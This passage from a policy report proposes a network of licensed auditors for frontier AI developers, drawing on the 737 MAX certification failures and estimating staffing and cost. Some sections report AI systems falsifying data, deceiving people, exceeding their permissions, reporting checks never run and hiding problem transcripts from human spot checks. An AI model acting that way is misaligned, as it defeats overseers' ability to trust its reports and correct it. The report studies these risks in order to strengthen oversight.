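There would also be too few audits to calculate a meaningful deficiency rate. The PCAOB reviews 64 audits a year at each Big Four firm, while an AI auditor might complete only four a year. If each of Northgate's four audits had a 20% chance of being deficient, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none were, and a single deficient audit would give it a rate of 25%. For the first few years, publishing each finding with an explanation would be more informative than publishing a percentage.

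### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't examine every part of an airliner itself, so it lets selected Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. In March 2017 it certified the 737 MAX, which had new flight-control software called MCAS. The software could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

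The FAA then asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself, provided the FAA stayed closely involved. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing seemed to have too few specialists, and some of its engineers knew little about key technical features of the aircraft. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate.

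MCAS had also changed during development from a fairly benign system into a much more aggressive one, and Boeing did not update some of the certification documents. Information about it was scattered across many files. Someone decided to remove it from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA group that assessed training needs didn't fully know about it. Something similar could easily happen at Halden. A model might gain a new tool after Northgate's tests, with the change recorded in one document and its danger in another.

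Boeing's delegates were under pressure too. According to Business Jet Traveler, a House investigation found that one delegate had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 without passing them to the FAA. The investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, but the international panel had independently found similar weaknesses in oversight.

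Northgate would be more independent than Boeing's delegates, because Halden wouldn't employ it. That would ease the pressure on the auditor, but the government would still lack knowledge. A licensing office that only reads reports may even find it harder to keep good engineers, since the interesting work would be at the auditors. Knowledge alone isn't enough either, because some FAA experts understood the problems they raised and were overruled. An official who overrules technical staff should have to sign a written explanation that the agency's inspector general can read.

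### What CAISI would have to keep in-house

If a separate office supervised the auditors, CAISI would be the obvious source of technical knowledge. It could delegate most routine testing, but it should keep enough work to know when an auditor is wrong:

- It should run at least one or two full evaluations a year from beginning to end, so that its staff know how such work goes wrong.
- It should keep a set of tests that no auditor or developer has seen, to compare with auditors' results.
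- It should talk directly to developers' engineers. If it learns about a model only from Northgate, it will also inherit Northgate's misunderstandings.
- It should do the first tests of any dangerous ability that no earlier model had, and delegate them only once the methods work.
- It should analyse serious incidents and keep the classified work.

CAISI already runs evaluations and keeps some tests private. The fourth item would be the hardest to protect in a busy year. The aviation panel recommended that the FAA have enough experienced staff that it would never have to delegate a task for lack of engineers. CAISI would need the same, or it would end up delegating work on the newest and strangest risks, which it most needs to understand, because nobody had time for it.

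### Who should read which version

A report that is complete enough for a regulator may be useful to an attacker, so the network needs several versions.

| Reader | What they should get | What they should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Halden's board committee | The full report, including disagreements within the audit team | Classified details, and the names of staff who spoke in confidence |
| The licensing office | The full report at the same time as the board, and the audit file on request | Classified details, except for staff with clearance |
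| CAISI | Methods, results, successful attacks and any classified findings | Business information that has no bearing on the tests |
| The public | Scope, model version, conclusions, confidence, and a list of what is missing and why | Working attacks and genuine trade secrets |

Northgate should send the report directly to the board committee, because managers who receive it first can delay it or add a reassuring summary. Since companies can often require redactions, the licensing office should compare the full and public versions and state whether the public one is a fair summary. The law should also set a publication date so that an administration can't hold back an embarrassing report indefinitely.

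The PCAOB's 12 months of privacy would be far too long here because Halden might have replaced the model by then. Keeping exploitable weaknesses private for 30 days, with one possible extension, would preserve much of the incentive to repair them.

Halden's board should also see how Northgate performed when it was itself inspected, since auditors may not volunteer those results. According to FM Magazine's *PCAOB gives audit committees guidance on inspections of audit firms* (2012), some company boards' audit committees had complained that their auditors declined to discuss inspection results.

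### What an adverse finding should trigger

The response to an audit finding should match the danger. If Northgate finds gaps in Halden's logs, a 30-day deadline to fix them and a retest should be enough. Halden would be fined if it missed the deadline.

Northgate's actual finding about Halden-4 is more serious because the model exceeds Halden's own limit for hacking ability and its safeguards don't stop a persistent attacker. Halden should have to restrict the model until it passes a retest. For example, Halden could offer the model only to customers it has vetted, or release it without the tools that make attacks easy. The restriction should also cover risky uses inside the company.

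An emergency order is for cases that can't wait for a retest, such as a model breaking into other organisations' systems. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue one. Stopping the model on Halden's computers would not help much if a thief already had the weights, so the order might also have to cover warnings to likely targets.

The FAA's response to the first 737 MAX crash shows the danger of choosing too mild a measure. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the agency ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots how to respond if the aircraft's tail controls moved by themselves. Airlines kept flying the aircraft. A second crash four months later killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after that, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

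Officials under pressure will often hope that a small measure is enough, so the law should set some responses in advance. If a licensed auditor finds that a model crosses a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, a restriction on the model could begin automatically. Halden could appeal within days, and an official could lift the restriction but would have to publish the reasons. An auditor's mistake would sometimes delay a safe model, but the delay would be short, and officials could ignore a finding only publicly.

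### Liability and safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that meets stated conditions from some legal claims. Supporters argue that this makes companies more candid with auditors. Suppose a Halden engineer knows that Halden-4 once got around its monitoring. If people who sue Halden can use whatever the engineer tells Northgate, Halden's lawyers will advise the engineer to give short answers, and Northgate may never hear about the incident.

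Accounting partly supports this argument. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps exchanges between inspectors and audit firms confidential, and the PCAOB states that its findings are not conclusive for legal liability. Firms can therefore discuss a weak audit without giving a claimant everything needed to win a lawsuit. But this confidentiality also creates the uncertainty over the Big Four's results, because it would hide a regulator that had given in to the firms.

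The opposing argument is that protection lets a company use a clean audit to defend itself against claims, as CDT warned. Suppose a repair would cost Halden $30 million and reduce the chance of a $2 billion liability by two percentage points. The repair is worth doing because it would save Halden an expected $40 million. If a clean audit would defeat half of all claims, the expected saving falls to $20 million, which is less than the cost of the repair, so Halden makes more money by leaving the fault alone.

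The 737 MAX shows why regulatory compliance is a poor excuse when a product fails. According to the House committee, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was flawed. A court that treated Northgate's clean opinion as a complete defence would make the same mistake about AI.

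Both arguments can be right, because the law could protect what Halden tells Northgate without shielding Halden from liability for what it does. Claimants could not use interview notes or the audit report as evidence, but they could still obtain the original logs and emails and sue over what happened. This would encourage candour and still leave Halden with a reason to make the $30 million repair.

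If Congress wanted to offer more to attract companies to a voluntary scheme, it should attach conditions. Halden would have to show that it gave Northgate full access, made every repair on time and was still running the version Northgate had examined. The harm would also have to fall within the audit's scope, so an audit of hacking risk would be no defence if the model helped someone make a poison. Even then, a claimant should be able to defeat the defence by proving that Halden knew about the danger.

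Auditors also need some protection, since a single claim could ruin a small one. But the FRONTIER Act's near-total immunity for licensed auditors seems too generous, because a careless auditor could lose almost nothing except its licence. A better rule would cap Northgate's liability for honest mistakes at the amount of insurance the licensing office required it to carry, and remove the cap if it hid a finding or signed for work it hadn't done. Insurers would then have their own reason to examine Northgate's methods, and might raise its premium long before anyone moved to revoke its licence.

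## Estimating the staff and money a network needs

Under plausible but invented assumptions, a network covering six frontier developers would need about 67 auditors and cost about $33 million a year. If the developers released models twice as often, it would need about 97 auditors and cost about $49 million a year. Either amount is small for the industry but several times CAISI's budget, and hiring enough auditors would be harder than finding the money.

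### Who could do the work now

METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news item about a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Barnes said METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money it needed, but couldn't find enough qualified people.

Much of METR's staff is already busy. A single update on what public models can do, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), lists eleven contributors, equal to almost a third of METR's August headcount.

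Apollo Research's staff is harder to count. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) mentions three people in its San Francisco office and a goal of at least ten by the end of the year, but gives no total. Evaluations had become Apollo's second priority, behind research into whether future models will scheme, meaning covertly work against their developers. Another team was building Watcher, a commercial product that monitors coding agents. An evaluator's headcount can therefore be much larger than the number of people it can spare for audits.

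Money seems to have become easier to find. In December 2024 Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for long-term donors of seven-figure sums, and its leaders spent a lot of their time fundraising. By January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and cited fast-growing market demand for its work. Governments already pay for a little auditing capacity. The UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

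Pay is the government's biggest disadvantage. The private-sector pay figures here come from two job listings, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* and Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, and from *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile blog post about another METR vacancy.

| Employer and post | Pay |
|---|---|
| METR, running evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 |
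| METR, investigating cyber incidents | $402,048–$578,583 |
| Apollo Research, evaluations in London (2025 listing) | £100,000–£200,000, or about $135,000–$270,000 |
| US government, ordinary pay scale | At most about $200,000 |

The lowest salary for METR's evaluation post is well above the top of the ordinary federal scale. AI laboratories compete for the same people and can also offer shares, which nonprofits and agencies cannot. CAISI can offer public service and access to secrets, and has attracted good people that way. But to hire dozens of them, it would probably need Congress to let it pay more.

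### Bottlenecks besides headcount

A bigger team can't always make up for a short test. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, according to its paper *A Science of Scheming*. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 41–51% of Astra's samples contained a remark that it might be in a test. Because of these remarks and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Twice as many testers might not have helped much, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

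A network can have enough staff in total and still have too few specialists. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, or nobody can audit that role. If Halden has experts in 15 kinds of work, a team of eight can't meet that standard. The network could share a few specialists among several teams, but when two audits needed the same specialist at once, one would have to wait.

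Computing power can cost nearly as much as an employee. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits. Small evaluators also have to protect their computing accounts. Ottenheimer estimates that METR lost roughly $600,000 through an access key that attackers stole in March, more than the top salary for either METR post.

Classified tests add two more limits. Sexton expects getting classified information to be more cumbersome for private auditors than for a government agency, and a security clearance can take many months. The tests also need a secure room with enough computing power to run a frontier model. If six developers each release four models a year and each model needs three weeks of classified testing, the tests would take up 72 weeks of room time a year. The network would then need at least two rooms, or would have to reserve these tests for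 the most worrying models.

### A worked estimate

The following assumptions are all illustrative:

- Six developers each make four major releases a year, which means 24 audits.
- Each audit takes eight people six weeks.
- Each auditor can work on audits for 44 weeks a year.
- Six more auditors are resident at each developer, the number METR has at Anthropic.
- A second team repeats one audit in six.
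- Each auditor costs $500,000 a year, including benefits and office space.

The release audits take

24 × 8 × 6 = 1,152 person-weeks, and 1,152 / 44 ≈ 26 full-time staff

The four repeat audits take 192 person-weeks, or about a year's work for 4 staff, and there are 36 residents. In total, the network needs about 67 people and $33 million a year.

The cost per person is reasonable for the United States. The midpoint of METR's salary range for evaluation staff is about $395,000, and adding 25% for benefits and offices brings it to $493,000. At the London salaries in Apollo's listing, the same team would cost about half as much.

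The length of the audits is more uncertain. METR's October assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Apollo Research has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months (roughly 100 person-weeks) to study one kind of risk. The 48 person-weeks assumed here fall between the two.

An estimate of four releases a year is probably too low. Apollo lists assessments of six OpenAI releases between 11 December 2025 and 3 September 2026, a rate of nearly seven a year. The actual rate could be higher, since Apollo may not have tested every model OpenAI released.

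| Illustrative case | Release audits | Repeats | Residents | Total staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four releases per developer | 26 | 4 | 36 | 67 | $33 million |
| Eight releases per developer | 52 | 9 | 36 | 97 | $49 million |
| Four releases, fifteen-week audits | 65 | 11 | 36 | 112 | $56 million |

Doubling the release rate raises the total by less than half, because the number of residents stays the same. The network would still need almost three times the staff METR had in August.

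The basic case costs more than three times CAISI's regular $10 million budget, and the faster one almost five times. That budget could pay for 20 people at $500,000 each, too few even for the release audits in the basic case. Developers could pay for the auditors, so CAISI wouldn't have to cover the full cost. But the estimate excludes computing, secure rooms, and the officials who would supervise the auditors. If each release audit used $400,000 of computing, the basic case would cost another $9.6 million.

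The average also hides busy periods. If releases came at random times, about 24 × 6 / 52 = 2.77 audits would be under way at once on average. The chance that exactly *k* were under way would be

P(k) = e^(−2.77) × 2.77^k / k!

Four teams would be too few about 15% of the time. A fifth would reduce that to about 6% and cost another $4 million a year. Real releases may cluster more than this estimate assumes, since developers watch each other. Apollo's list dates both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to 5 February 2026.

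### The Pentagon's shortage of assessors

The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how hard it is to match compulsory checks to the supply of assessors. Many contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information need a Level 2 certificate, which involves an assessment by an accredited private firm. A new phase would have made outside assessments compulsory for many contractors from 10 November 2026. In July the department suspended that phase and began a 60-day review, according to Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*.

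ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reported that the Government Accountability Office found the Defense Department hadn't planned properly for outside problems, such as a possible shortage of certified assessors.

Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* disputes that there is a shortage. Its count of individual assessors and the figures from Pacific CMMC Intelligence, a website about certification in the Pacific region, roughly indicate supply and demand.

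| Measure | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Certified individual assessors | 1,013, including 596 who can lead a team | June 2026 |
| Certifications completed that month | 279 | June 2026 |
| Firms with a full or conditional Level 2 certificate | 1,042 | February 2026 |
| Firms expected to need an outside assessment | About 76,000 | Estimate reported with the February count |

About 75,000 firms therefore still lacked a certificate in February. Many were probably not ready for an assessment, so the number waiting for one was probably smaller. But at June's rate, certifying all of them would take more than 22 years.

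Summit 7's *Are there really too few CMMC assessors* argues that there was spare capacity every month from November 2025 through July 2026. It estimates that 1,013 people could form about 405 teams, after allowing for the separate assessor who must check each team's work. Even if only half of them were active, they could have done about 405 assessments in June, well above the 279 completed. Summit 7 works in the CMMC market and has a commercial reason to tell contractors to get ready, but its argument about current demand is convincing.

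KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck*, from another firm in this market, describes a seven-year rollout in which demand peaks at about 16,000 certifications a year. That is more than 1,300 a month, while all 405 teams, if active, could do about 810 a month. So assessors could have spare time now and still be badly overbooked later, especially if contractors wait until a deadline forces them to act. Some regions can also have too few assessors. Pacific CMMC Intelligence counts only one assessment firm in the whole Asia-Pacific region and none in Guam.

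Alspach reports that the review concentrated on cost and complexity for smaller contractors. The shortage wasn't the official reason for the suspension. Self-assessments continue, and in October the department's task force set out short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

A frontier AI network would have a handful of clients instead of 76,000, but it couldn't train auditors as easily. CMMC's Level 2 assessors work from a fixed list of 110 security requirements, which a newcomer can learn, whereas AI auditors often have to design their own tests. A sudden suspension could also do lasting damage to such a small market, because an evaluator that had hired ten people for a new legal duty might be reluctant to hire for one again.

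### Reducing or sharing the work

The obvious remedies differ a lot in how many people they would save. These figures apply each one separately to the 67-person example.

| Remedy | Staff needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Start with three developers | 33 | The other three go unaudited at first |
| Audit each company twice a year instead of at every release | 51 | A dangerous release may fall between audits |
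| Charge developers a fee | 67 | It doesn't create experts |
| Share test suites | About 63 | Auditors share blind spots |
| Borrow staff from other organisations | 67 | The lender loses them |
| Let AI do a third of each release audit | 58 | The AI may be wrong or deceptive |

Starting with fewer developers saves the most and gives new auditors time to learn. The authority should extend the audit requirement to more developers when enough auditors have room for new clients, rather than on a fixed date, when they might all be busy. It should choose the first developers by how dangerous their models are. Otherwise, it might start with the most cooperative ones, which probably need audits least.

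Another advantage of auditing whole companies is that the number of audits doesn't rise when companies release models faster. At eight releases a year, the network would still need 51 people, compared with 97 if it audited each release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A sensible compromise would be two full audits a year and a short check of each release for the most dangerous abilities. The short checks would use up some of the savings, and company-wide audits might use up more by taking longer than six weeks.

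Developer fees would easily cover the $33 million budget. Split equally among six developers, that is $5.5 million each, or 0.11% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year. Pooling the fees would also reduce conflicts of interest. Public money is harder to get, even with support in Congress. Transformer reports that members tried to give CAISI more than $20 million through the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a House rule barred them from exceeding the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Part of any fee should pay for training, since otherwise auditors may use the money to outbid each other for the same people.

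Sharing tests saves auditors from each building their own. If writing tests takes a quarter of each release audit, that work requires about six and a half full-time people, and a central team of three might do it for everyone. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. But tests quickly become too easy to be useful. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored near the maximum on Apollo's tests of sabotage ability in October and beat the human baselines, so those tests can no longer measure how much further its abilities extend.

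Secondments can put rare skills where the network needs them, though they don't increase the total number of experts. A government weapons scientist might spend three weeks with Northgate, or a Northgate tester might spend six months at CAISI while waiting for a clearance. Borrowing staff from AI laboratories is riskier. A Halden engineer who will return to Halden shouldn't judge Halden's models, and also has a competitive interest in the outcome of a rival's audit.

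### AI tools that do part of an audit

AI tools are probably the only remedy that could expand auditing as fast as AI is advancing. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, AI helped just three people produce a more revealing report than OpenAI's own.

METR's progress report found that, when progress was easy to verify, AI agents at the leading companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding an existing program or looking for security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling an adversary. Northgate could therefore ask an AI to rerun Halden's tests, search its logs for missing records and check that the version on sale matches the one Halden tested. It shouldn't ask an AI to decide whether Halden's safeguards are adequate.

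The AI's work needs checking even on suitable tasks. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. An AI auditor might do the same and report a check that it never ran. Northgate should require the AI to link every finding to a record that a person can open. Northgate should also rerun some of the checks that found no problem, because a missed problem produces no finding to review.

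Auditors who use the audited company's own model also risk being deceived by it. The Hugging Face investigators warned that relying on OpenAI's AI could weaken their investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). Ottenheimer points out that the model had taken part in the incident, and that the investigators acknowledged their methods were not robust to it deceiving them. OpenAI also chose the 285 transcripts they studied on their first two visits, and they received the full set only on the third. None of this shows that the model hid anything, but the investigators couldn't rule it out.

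The UK AI Security Institute has developed a way to test for similar behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models act as research assistants in a simulated frontier laboratory while testers look for attempts to sabotage safety research. The testers also measure whether the models can tell a test from real use. Northgate could run such tests on its own AI assistant before trusting it with Halden's logs, but a good result would offer only limited reassurance if the assistant could tell it was being tested.

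Human spot checks are surprisingly weak against selective concealment. Suppose Halden has a million transcripts, and the AI assistant hides 50 that reveal a serious problem. If Northgate's staff read 2,000 unflagged transcripts at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 50 is

1 − (1 − 50/1,000,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.10

A second model from another developer would help much more. If it caught 80% of what the first model hid, it would find 40 of the 50. Northgate could also plant transcripts with known problems and see whether the assistant reports them, although a capable model might recognise the planted ones and report only those.

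Halden may refuse to let a rival's model process its confidential data, and reasonably so if the model runs on the rival's servers. The rival could instead install its model in a protected system at Halden, or Northgate could run an open-weight model there. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but they may be good enough to search logs, and Northgate could use the same version for the whole audit.

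AI assistance may not make audits cheaper. If it does a third of the work on release audits, it saves the work of about nine people, or $4.4 million a year, which is about $180,000 per audit. The Hugging Face investigators spent more than twice that per-audit saving on computing. A routine audit would probably need less, and prices may fall, but for now the better reason to use AI is that it can read a million transcripts, which is too many for eight people.
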